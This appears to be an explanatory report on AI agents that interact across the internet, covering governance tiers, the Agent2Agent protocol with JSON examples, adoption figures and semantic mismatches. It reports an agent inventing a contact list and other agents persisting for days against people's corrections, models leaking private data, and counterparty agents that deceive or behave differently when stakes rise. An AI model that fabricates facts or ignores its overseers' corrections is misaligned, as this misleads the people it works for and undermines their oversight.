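# AI agents that interact across the internet: communication protocols, misinformation and overload

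## How AI agents come to interact on the internet

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works towards a goal that a person has set. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and individuals use them to book travel and manage their inboxes. Many agents work alone, but some now exchange messages, edit the same files or read what other agents have published. Agents that interact in these ways may work for different people who have never agreed on any rules.

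An AI agent is a system that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. The language model does the planning. The software around it turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command or submitting a form, and feeds the results back as new text. That software can also pause for a person's approval, and the fewer the pauses, the more the agent does on its own. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots: a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent finds the relevant information, writes the email and sends it.

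An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Its *counterparty* is the other agent in an interaction, or that agent's principal. A *multi-agent system* is any set of two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do. Several running copies of one agent, each with its own task and its own record of events, count as several agents.

### Three channels between agents

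The most obvious way for agents to interact is by direct message. One agent sends a request, in ordinary prose or a fixed format, and another answers. Open standards for this include the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent discover another and delegate tasks to it. Both the sender and the receiver can keep a record of the message.

Agents also affect each other through shared artefacts such as documents, calendars and code repositories, even when they exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running OpenAI's o3 model, invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the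 file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

Agents are most loosely linked through public content that one agent writes and another happens to read, such as a web page, a product review or an entry in a directory of software tools. Much of this content already comes from agents. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The writing and reading agents have no relationship, and their principals may never learn that the agents affected each other.

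### Who sets the rules

Agents inside one company and agents that belong to strangers can all use these channels, but they differ in who can inspect, correct or stop them. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, classify systems by architecture. A closed system runs under a single point of control, while an open one joins agents from many developers. Reid and colleagues classify them by governance and use three tiers, because agents from different developers may or may not share a set of rules. The tier depends on the minimum set of shared rules that binds any two interacting agents, so a purchasing agent can pass through all three tiers in an afternoon without any change to its software.

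Suppose a company tells its agent to obtain server hardware. The agent first asks the IT department's agent whether it has any spare machines. This is *singular governance*, in which one organisation runs every agent in the system. The company sets both agents' permissions, holds both sets of logs and can shut either agent down. The agents may still misunderstand each other, but staff can trace the mistake and usually undo it.

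There are no spare machines, so the agent goes to an online marketplace where sellers have their own agents. This is the *federated governance* tier, in which several organisations take part under rules they have all accepted. Reid and colleagues describe how such a purchase can go wrong. The buyer authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiation, which lasts days, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within one company this could be corrected internally, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the practical remedy is the marketplace operator's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have helped, but only the marketplace can introduce one. The parties' interests also diverge at this tier,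 since the seller's agent does better when the buyer's agent pays more.

The agent finds a seller on the open web for the one part still missing. The web is an *open environment*, a setting where interacting agents share no governing authority or agreed rules. The buyer may be unable to tell whom the seller's agent works for, or even whether it is dealing with an AI. Tools pose the same problem. In a hypothetical case from the report, a purchasing agent picks a product-comparison service from a public directory, and the service skews its comparisons or secretly collects the buyer's data. There is no review board to remove the service and no forum for complaints.

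Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every counterparty on the open internet as a possible adversary, however cooperative it first appears. A company that still deploys an agent there can limit what the agent does, for instance by letting it collect quotes while a person makes the payment. Alternatively, the company can adopt voluntary standards and have its agent deal only with others that verifiably follow them. The second option keeps the agent more useful, but it needs registries and reputation systems that their report describes as largely immature.

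A company can also end up in a higher tier without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system contains an agent the company does not control.

### Agents in use in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups about the market in mid-2026. Firms had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Productivity agents working for different employees could also interact by accident in a shared calendar or codebase. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

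Firms tightly restricted what their customer-facing agents could do. These agents typically extracted information from submitted documents or answered queries from a handbook, refusing when the handbook had no answer. When such a system contained several agents, one usually passed the whole conversation to the next and took no further part, which left little room for misunderstanding. In commercial negotiation, too, mostly only one side used an agent. Pactum, for example, supplied agents that bargained with Walmart's suppliers, who were still represented by humans.

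Consumers moved faster than companies because they could install agents without approval from risk and compliance staff. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building personal agents, came out in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its users' agents checked in to flights, navigated customer-service systems and managed personal accounts. Consumer agents thus began to appear as "users" of ordinary company services. This account is based on conversations with selected firms, which show the pattern but not how common it was. The report does not directly analyse interactions between different consumers' agents.

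The most visible change since then has come in that gap. Instinct, a personal agent from the start-up Spear Street Technology, attracted attention in August 2026 while still invitation-only. Early users described it as "OpenClaw for normal people", according to the newsletter Sources. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that it connects to a user's email, messages and calendar and can draw on audio, location and screen data. Instinct also has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, so people can text or call it as they would a human assistant.

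SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026) put Instinct's value at $2.5 billion in late August. A month later it was $10 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language interview with the founder, Noah Shinn. The interview also reports user growth of 10 to 11% a day and more than $1 billion in annualised transactions, about half of them in travel.

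These agents already message each other. Hylak's *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (2026) reproduces September posts from two users. One had asked his Instinct agent to get a Netflix code from his sister's, and the other had sent hers to her boyfriend's to plan a surprise. In early October the company let its agent join group chats, including chats with people who have no Instinct account (商傳媒, *Instinct推AI聊天幫手 群組協作免帳號提升便利*, 2026). The two posts show that this happens, but not how often. Both also involve a single product, so although the agents had different principals, one company ran them and could set terms for both. That puts them closer to the marketplace than to the open web.

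Messaging between unrelated products looks much less developed. *Your Agent Should Talk to Mine* presents Mahilo, a protocol for personal agents from different users and frameworks. Its developer says the communication layer is straightforward and privacy is the real problem. Another attempt, *Masumi Agent Messenger*, had 44 followers on Product Hunt.

Hylak explains why privacy is hard to protect when agents talk to each other. When a personal agent looks up its user's emails, ordinary code that the agent cannot change restricts the search to that user's account, however the request is worded. This restriction doesn't help once two agents converse, because the first agent is allowed to see its user's data and privacy depends on how much of it the agent passes on. A flatmate's agent might reasonably ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap lately, but it should not be able to ask for his most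 embarrassing purchase. Both questions draw on the same list of orders, so a permission that covers the list cannot allow one and block the other.

Hylak expects the models to take over this job by following something like a social contract. Tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, give some reason to doubt this. Models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. The tests did not involve Instinct, whose maker says its agents will not share a user's information without clear permission. But Hylak also argues that several narrow agents that talk to each other may be safer than one agent with access to everything, because a therapy agent without email access, for example, could not write to a colleague.

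### Why testing each agent is not enough

Testing each agent thoroughly before release can miss faults that arise when agents work together, as an invented example from Reid and colleagues shows. A contractor asks the company's assistant for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference. The assistant passes the request on accurately, in plain prose, to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Tested alone, the assistant reports requests correctly and the booking agent gets most bookings right. The fault is in the handoff, and a form with an empty box for the departure airport would have exposed it.

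Faults of this kind are common. In a study by Cemri and colleagues that the report cites, roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating. Other faults take time to develop. The phantom contact list grew out of one agent's invention, a second agent's empty file and days of activity around it. A test that asks a model a question and grades the answer would end long before such a fault appeared.

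How new the problem is depends on what it is compared with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain-language summary of the report, states that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but later states that entirely new types of failure emerge when agents interact. Both statements can be true if the first compares agents with human organisations, which have long had garbled instructions and price-fixing, and the second compares a group of agents with a single agent.

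Testing agents individually is still useful, because better agents would pass on fewer mistakes. In a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task, Barrak found that a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. But to learn how a group behaves, testers have to assemble the agents in a sandbox, let them interact over many rounds and deliberately break things to see whether the damage spreads. They need many repeated runs, because the number of possible situations grows steeply with each added agent and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

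The company with the purchasing agent can do this for its own two agents. It cannot load the marketplace sellers' agents into its sandbox, so it must rely on the operator to arrange joint tests, or build imitation sellers and hope they resemble the real ones. On the open web, it does not know which agents its own will encounter. A stranger's agent may behave well in a trial but differently once real money is at stake, and conditions can shift within months as new agents arrive. The company can still test its own side by having people play a hostile seller and seeing what its agent gives away.

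## How one agent gives work to another: the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) sets out how an agent advertises what it can do, how another agent sends it work, and how the two track the job until it ends. Before A2A, companies whose agents ran on different frameworks had to write new integration code for every pairing, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

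In each exchange, a *client* requests work and an agent called the *server* does it. The client can be another agent or an ordinary application acting for a user. An agent can hold both roles at once. For example, an airline's agent that is serving a passenger may also be a client of a hotel's agent.

Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's evening flight from Sydney to Melbourne, and her personal agent asks the airline's agent for another seat. The airline and the wording below are invented, and the messages leave out some required fields, but the steps follow version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

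### Reading the Agent Card

The passenger's agent first needs the airline's *Agent Card*, a machine-readable file that describes the airline's agent. Every A2A server has to make one available. The usual place is a fixed path on the company's web domain, ending in `agent-card.json`, so a client that knows the domain can find the card without searching. A client can also get cards from a registry, or its developer can configure them in advance. In simplified form, the airline's card looks like this:

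```json
{
  "name": "Example Air Rebooking Agent",
  "description": "Moves passengers to other Example Air flights.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": "Example Air",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "(address for requests)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": "OAuth 2.0",
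  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "rebook",
      "name": "Rebook a passenger",
      "description": "Finds and books a replacement flight.",
      "tags": ["flights"] }
  ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` list gives the addresses where the agent accepts requests and the technical formats it supports. The airline puts the entries in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it can. A2A has three official formats, and an agent that offers more than one must provide the same functions in each. Each entry also has a version number, because clients and servers built for different versions of A2A may be incompatible.

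The passenger's agent uses the `skills` list to judge whether an agent is right for the job. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) compares the sample requests in this list to product copy. The comparison fits because the airline writes its own card, and A2A does not test whether the agent can do what the card describes. The `provider` field is optional, so a valid card need not name the organisation behind the agent. The card also doesn't need a digital signature, which would let clients check who issued it.

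The card also lists the accepted ways to log in. A2A has no login system of its own and relies on common web methods such as API keys and OAuth 2.0. The client gets its credential outside the protocol and attaches it to every request. With OAuth 2.0, for example, the passenger could sign in on the airline's website and allow her agent to manage her bookings. The agent would then receive a token without seeing her password.

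The airline's agent has to check the credential each time, then apply the airline's own rules about what this client may see or change. If the client asks about a task that belongs to another passenger, the agent should return the same "not found" error as for a task that doesn't exist. A different error would reveal that the task exists.

### From message to task

The passenger's agent can now send its request:

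```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "You cancelled flight EX412 tonight. Please move booking K7QX2 to another flight to Melbourne." }
    ]
  }
}
```

A full message also has a label for the sender's role. The client's label is "user", even when the client is an AI agent. Each part of the message holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.

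A2A standardises this envelope and leaves the contents to the two agents, so a vague request in ordinary prose is valid. The protocol would not by itself have prevented the mistake in the earlier example of the contractor's flight to Sydney, where the booking agent guessed wrongly at a detail the prose request had left out.

The airline's agent can respond in two ways. It can answer a simple question, such as one about baggage allowances, with a single message that ends the exchange. For longer work it creates a *task*, which is a record of the job with its own ID and a current state. Here the agent creates a task, finds two suitable flights and needs to know which one the passenger wants:

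```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "trip-5",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "parts": [
          { "text": "There are seats at 21:10 tonight and 07:05 tomorrow. Which flight?" }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The task is now on hold. The passenger's agent can ask her or apply a preference she has already given, and A2A treats both the same. Her agent then sends a new message with the same task ID, and the airline's agent resumes work. The context ID groups everything in one conversation, so a later request for a hotel voucher could be a new task under `trip-5`.

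A2A handles vague requests mainly by letting the server's agent stop and ask. This only works if the agent notices that something is missing, and the booking agent in the Sydney example did not.

A task can be in any of eight states, plus a ninth value for "unknown":

| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The server is processing it | Yes |
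| Input required | The server needs more information | Yes, after an answer |
| Auth required | The server needs a credential or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| Completed | The server has finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | No |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | No |
| Rejected | The server declined the task, at the start or later | No |

### When a person has to approve

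The passenger chooses the 21:10 flight. It costs $140 more and she would give up her right to a refund, so the airline wants her consent before its agent books anything. The agent puts the task on hold again and explains why:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-81",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "parts": [
          { "text": "The 21:10 flight costs $140 more, with no refund. The passenger must approve this in our app." }
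        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The A2A Protocol specification lists human approval of a destructive action as one use for this state, although the name suggests a login problem. The passenger's agent alerts her, and she approves the change in the airline's app. Her approval goes straight to the airline, as is the default under A2A. Two agents can agree to pass credentials through the protocol itself, but then every agent along the way may be able to read them.

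A request may pass through several agents. If the passenger's agent had received the job from her employer's travel assistant, it could put its own task on hold in the same state and pass the request up to the assistant. The assistant could do the same, and so on until the request reached someone who could answer it.

A2A does not guarantee that a person gives the authorisation. The client may get it from a human, another agent or another service, or provide it directly. If the airline wants a human decision, it has to build that into its own approval step, for instance by asking for the passenger's fingerprint in the app. Separate payment standards cover how to prove that she agreed to the price.

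### Following the task

Once the passenger has approved the change, the airline's agent can continue without waiting for another message from her agent, so her agent needs a way to find out what happened.

By default, a client that sends a message waits for the response until the task ends or goes on hold. Ghumare considers this sensible for an answer that takes five seconds but bad for a research job that takes twenty minutes, and says it is the most likely reason that calls time out. The client can ask for an immediate response instead. The A2A Protocol specification is confusing on this point. Its description of sending a message requires an immediate response, but its description of the settings makes waiting the default.

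For longer tasks, the client has three options. The simplest is *polling*, where the client requests the task's current state at intervals. This works even if the client's firewall blocks all incoming connections, but the client makes many requests when nothing has changed and receives updates late.

With *streaming*, the server keeps a connection open and sends each update as it happens. A client that loses the connection may miss some messages. If the task has not ended, the client can subscribe again, and the server must first send the task's current state. If the task has ended, the client can fetch its final state by polling.

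With *push notifications*, the client gives the server a web address, and the server sends updates there. This suits jobs that last for hours, such as waiting overnight for a seat to come free. The client must check that each notification carries the right credentials and concerns a task it expects, and it should handle duplicates. The server should refuse addresses inside private networks. Otherwise a malicious client could register an address inside the airline's network and use the airline's agent to send requests to systems that outsiders cannot reach.

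### Results and failures

If all goes well, the airline's agent marks the task as completed and attaches the new itinerary:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [
      { "artifactId": "itinerary-1",
        "name": "New itinerary",
        "parts": [
          { "data": { "flight": "EX418", "departs": "21:10", "seat": "14C" } }
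        ] }
    ]
  }
}
```

A2A calls a result like this an *artefact*, which can be a document, an image or structured data. Developers are supposed to return results as artefacts rather than messages, because the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history and the client can't assume that an important one will be there later. If the passenger might need to prove what the airline offered her, her agent should keep its own copy of the offer.

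If instead the last seat on the 21:10 flight sells while the passenger is deciding, the airline's agent marks the task as failed and may attach an explanation. The passenger's agent cannot reopen the task, but it can start a new one in the same conversation and refer back to the old one. If the airline's agent had declined the job, perhaps because a partner airline had issued the ticket, the correct state would have been "rejected".

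A failure halfway through is harder to handle. The airline's agent might have released the passenger's original booking and then failed to secure the new seat. Her agent could not tell this from the "failed" state alone, so it would depend on whatever explanation the airline's agent included.

A2A also has no undo command. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counts eleven operations in version 1.0, and none of them reverses finished work. A client can ask the server to cancel a task, but the server only has to try, and the request may come too late. In the earlier marketplace example, a buyer lowered its spending limit during a negotiation. With A2A, the buyer's agent could have sent the seller that correction or tried to cancel. Once the deal had closed, the buyer would still have needed the marketplace's dispute process.

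### How MCP differs

The airline's agent might use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, to search for free seats and then change the booking. In each call, a tool does one specific thing, with defined inputs and outputs, while the airline's agent plans the overall job. Under A2A, the passenger's agent hands the whole job to the airline's agent, which plans how to do it.

The passenger's agent also cannot see the airline agent's model, tools, memory or reasoning. It sees only the card, the messages, the task's states and the artefact. This lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but it makes results harder to check. If the airline's agent had ignored a cheaper flight, the exchange might not have shown it.

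The division between the two protocols has become less sharp. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has drafted an extension that lets a tool respond with a long-running task or a request for more input instead of a finished result. A company could use this to offer something that behaves much like an agent, without A2A. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, use MCP as their primary route and A2A for conversational queries. Any count of A2A exchanges would therefore miss some of the work that agents hand to each other.

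### Who runs the standard

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and cited more than 50 technology partners. That June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many widely used open-source projects. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. The Agent Communication Protocol, a competing standard that IBM developed, merged into A2A in August 2025, but other rivals remain.

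The early versions changed quickly. Version 1.0, the first stable one, was frozen on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare warns that it invalidated nearly all the technical detail in guides from 2025, including his own. It also let an agent offer several interfaces on one card, and let a client that had lost a task's ID ask the server for a list of its tasks.

Developers could not all switch at once, because they mostly rely on ready-made software kits for their programming language. According to the second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide, the JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification froze. Rijo says that 1.0.1 was the stable version in November 2026 and that 1.1 was close to release.

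In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. The foundation announced the move on 17 August, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) followed on 27 August. The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation too, so A2A only moved from the parent's general portfolio to its specialist body for AI agents, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports. The Agentic AI Foundation told Axios that it had grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250. Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

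The Agentic AI Foundation argues that this arrangement protects companies that build on A2A from the product decisions of any single vendor. This is useful because A2A began at Google and its supporters include direct competitors. The foundation maintains the standard, but no central operator runs the agents or the connections between them, so no A2A authority could disconnect the airline's agent if it cheated passengers.

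### Declared support and actual use

The most widely repeated figure for A2A adoption counts the organizations that support it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the count at more than 150 in April, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. Neither announcement defines support. Rijo's headline figure, by contrast, is that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The two counts are compatible because they cover different groups and because a company can support a standard without running any agents that use it.

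The Linux Foundation also reported over 22,000 stars for A2A on GitHub, and Ghumare put the number at roughly 25,000 in August. Developers use stars to bookmark projects, so the count is a sign of interest, but most of those who starred A2A may never have connected two companies' agents.

The large cloud providers have built A2A into their services. Google Cloud lets customers build and run A2A agents, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry lets agents accept A2A requests and find outside agents, and AWS can host A2A servers through its Bedrock AgentCore service. The task states in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation match those in the specification. These services make A2A easy to adopt and suggest that the providers expect demand, but they don't show how many customers use A2A or whether those customers' agents communicate with agents outside the company.

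Better evidence of use between companies comes from smartphones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long job to an app's agent, control the app through that agent or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to integrate with Huawei's assistant and those of other Android phone makers. People can start WeChat messages, voice calls and video calls through an assistant, with a dual authorisation step.

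Here one company's agent does pass work to another company's software, but the phone maker sets the rules for its own platform, much as a marketplace operator does. The foundation gives no figures for how many people use these features or how many tasks pass between the companies.

The Linux Foundation lists production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but it doesn't name the companies or report any traffic, and it has a reason to present its own standard as a success. The Gradient Institute's researchers found few deliberate links between agents at the firms they consulted, though they may have missed the deployments the Linux Foundation was referring to. These accounts suggest that A2A is in use but that few companies yet rely on it to deal with outsiders.

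Some production use is within a single company. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes an assistant made up of several agents at Eon, a cloud data platform. When three of its specialist agents had to move out of the main program, her team connected them through A2A instead of designing a separate interface for each. The team would choose A2A again, but found that it did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. A company like Eon controls both ends of the connection and can add what is missing. The passenger's agent and the airline's agent could do so only if their makers first agreed on how.

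## What is still not standardised

Agents from two companies that have never dealt with each other need shared standards on five layers, or they must settle those details before they can work together. *Transport* carries data from one machine to the other. *Message format* sets how that data is arranged, so that the receiver can tell a question from an attached file. *Discovery* is how a client finds a suitable agent. *Task handling* covers jobs that take time, including how they pause, fail and end. *Meaning* is whether both sides understand the contents the same way.

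### Which layers the protocols cover

Two comparisons together cover these layers. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols by features such as how agents find each other and whether the protocol tracks sessions. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) scores 18 protocols on transport, structure and meaning, but does not score discovery separately.

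The lower layers look fairly settled. Yuan and colleagues give full marks to 13 of the 18 protocols for transport and to 12 for defining a message structure. In the smaller sample, Sander and colleagues found that every protocol for agent-to-agent communication carries both text and structured data and keeps a session's state. The layer that handles meaning is weaker. Yuan and colleagues single out A2A, Agora and a lesser-known protocol called PXP as exceptions, but most of the others leave clarification and checking to whoever builds the agents. These scores are based on the researchers' reading of the specifications and don't measure how well agents understand each other in practice.

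The table combines the two comparisons and adds two newer protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a peer-to-peer design for agents across the internet, and Agora comes from researchers at Oxford. Agentic Resource Discovery appeared in summer 2026, with authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases. A dash means that a layer is outside a protocol's main job.

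| Protocol | Transport | Message format | Discovery | Task handling | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | HTTP or a local link | Fixed | Lists a server's tools once connected | Partly | No |
| A2A | HTTP | Fixed envelope, free contents | Agent Card, no standard registry | Yes | Partly: the server can ask questions |
| ANP | HTTP | Fixed or negotiated | Standard agent descriptions | Partly | Partly: shared context and checks |
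| Agora | HTTP | Negotiated | No central registry | Partly | Negotiated |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | HTTP | – | Yes | – | – |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | HTTP | Fixed, for purchases | – | Checkout steps | Purchase terms only |

All but one of the protocols covered in *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) use HTTP, the web's ordinary transport. The exception is a proposal called AGTP, which would move agent traffic off HTTP. Protocol names also overlap. Between them, Branscombe and the two comparisons mention five different protocols abbreviated to "ACP". David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". She points out that control of discovery is valuable because whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find.

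### What a shared standard saves

A common standard reduces the work of connecting systems. Without one, connecting each of 20 systems to the other 19 takes 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 connections, counting each pair once. If all 20 adopt one standard, each needs a single adapter, for a total of 20. The gap widens as more systems join, since a twenty-first would need 20 new connections without the standard but only one adapter with it.

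In practice the saving is smaller, because few industries connect every pair and an adapter still takes work. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports an estimate by Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, for deals with the platforms that sell publishers' ad space. He estimates that custom integrations take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. This is one executive's estimate, but a five- to sevenfold saving is more believable than the textbook ratio.

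Advertising also has two rival standards for agents, AAMP and AdCP, and ad buyers have to choose between them. The two standards overlap on 13 functions, according to *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (Rijo, 2026). If ten of the 20 systems pick each standard, they still build 20 adapters, but only 90 of the 190 pairs can connect. If every system supports both standards, all the pairs can connect, using 40 adapters. That is twice as many as a single standard would need but far fewer than one for each of the 190 pairs, so a few rival standards are inconvenient but manageable for an industry.

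### When versions of one standard do not match

A single standard can split too. A2A changed enough between version 0.3, from July 2025, and version 1.0 that software written for one cannot read the other without help. Ghumare lists the differences, including these:

| Part of the protocol | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent accepts requests | One `url` on the card | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
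| Command to send a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| State of a running task | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Text inside a message | `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}` | `{"text": "Hello"}` |

Most of these changes only rename or rearrange things, but a program that looks for the word `working` will not find it. As a safeguard, an A2A client states its version with each request, and a server that does not support that version returns an error. The job still fails, but the error gives the reason. The official software kits also have a compatibility mode, and the Python kit handles both versions.

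Published Agent Cards show how slowly such changes spread. In July 2026, Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, checked 22,341 web hosts from the APIs.io catalogue. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports that only 65 providers had a card. Fifteen of them still kept it at an address that A2A had abandoned a year earlier and that current clients do not check. Lane blames a lack of feedback to companies that publish faulty cards.

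Lane judged only ten of the 65 cards fully valid, but that number is probably too low. He marked cards down for using `supportedInterfaces` and for having no `url`, but according to Ghumare, `supportedInterfaces` replaced `url` in version 1.0. Some of the cards that failed may therefore have been up to date. An ordinary developer could easily make the same mistake.

The number of cards has since grown quickly. The catalogue's page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers, 258 of them with valid cards, and Lane (2026), in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card*, refers to 934 valid cards by mid-November. Many of these cards do not describe agents offering to do work. Lane explains in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (2026) that most companies in his series have a card from the platform that hosts their documentation, with one generic skill. Even in July,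 some of the valid cards pointed to an MCP server. Their publishers wanted a standard way to describe a service to agents and had little interest in A2A itself.

The trade-press figure that 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A is also too vague to serve as an adoption rate. It comes from a picture caption in Rijo's article, and the caption doesn't identify the firms or define "use". Use could mean publishing an agent card, selling a product that supports A2A or running agents on it every day, and these would give very different counts. The article appeared on PPC Land, a site about digital advertising, so the 22 firms may not represent AI companies in general.

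### Two meanings of "confirmed"

Suppose now that both agents run the same version and every message arrives intact. A restaurant's agent asks a supplier's agent for 40 kg of sea bass on Friday at $30 a kilo. (The Agentic AI Foundation uses a similar case, in which the supplier may suggest a substitute.) The supplier's agent completes the task and returns this:

```json
{
  "orderId": "F-207",
  "item": "sea bass",
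  "quantityKg": 40,
  "pricePerKg": 30,
  "delivery": "Friday",
  "status": "confirmed"
}
```

The supplier uses "confirmed" to mean the order is in its system. The final quantity and price depend on Friday's catch, and staff may replace a missing fish with a similar one. The restaurant's agent interprets "confirmed" as a firm promise, so it cancels a backup order and puts sea bass on the menu. On Friday the restaurant receives 25 kg of bass and 15 kg of bream, at $34 a kilo.

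Neither agent broke a rule of A2A, and both companies' logs show a completed task. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an easier case, the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, and an A2A server can pause the task to do the same. But "Springfield" is well known to be ambiguous, whereas "confirmed" seems clear to both agents, so neither has a reason to ask.

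To avoid the mix-up, the agents would have to state whether the quantity is guaranteed, whether the price can change, whether the supplier may send another fish, and who pays if the delivery falls short. Yuan and colleagues argue that protocols should put such terms in a form that software can check, with conditions that must hold before and after each step. At present, developers mostly write the terms into prompts and custom code, which the other company's agent cannot see.

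*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental support for building clarification into the protocol. It proposes two new layers, one for types of message and one for agreeing on context and resolving ambiguity. On ambiguous requests from two datasets, the second layer raised accuracy by 13 to 72 percentage points over blind guessing, which is a weak baseline. When the task amounted to filling in known fields, the extra exchange of messages produced the gain even without the shared definitions. For orders like the restaurant's, asking for clarification might therefore achieve much of what a new layer would, provided that something prompts the agent to ask.

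### How KQML and FIPA ACL tried to fix meaning

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In the early 1990s they developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), in which every message begins with a *performative*, a word such as `ask` or `tell` that states what the sender is doing. Its successor was the Agent Communication Language (ACL) from FIPA, a standards body for software agents. ACL builds on speech-act theory, the philosophical idea that people often act by speaking, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise".

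In simplified ACL, the supplier might have accepted the order like this:

```text
(agree
  :sender    supplier-agent
  :receiver  restaurant-agent
  :content   "deliver 40 kg of sea bass on Friday"
  :ontology  seafood-orders)
```

The first word removes some of the doubt, because `agree` commits the sender to an action, whereas `inform` only reports a fact. ACL also has `confirm`, but it tells the receiver that something it was unsure about is true. An agent that followed the standard would not have used it to accept an order.

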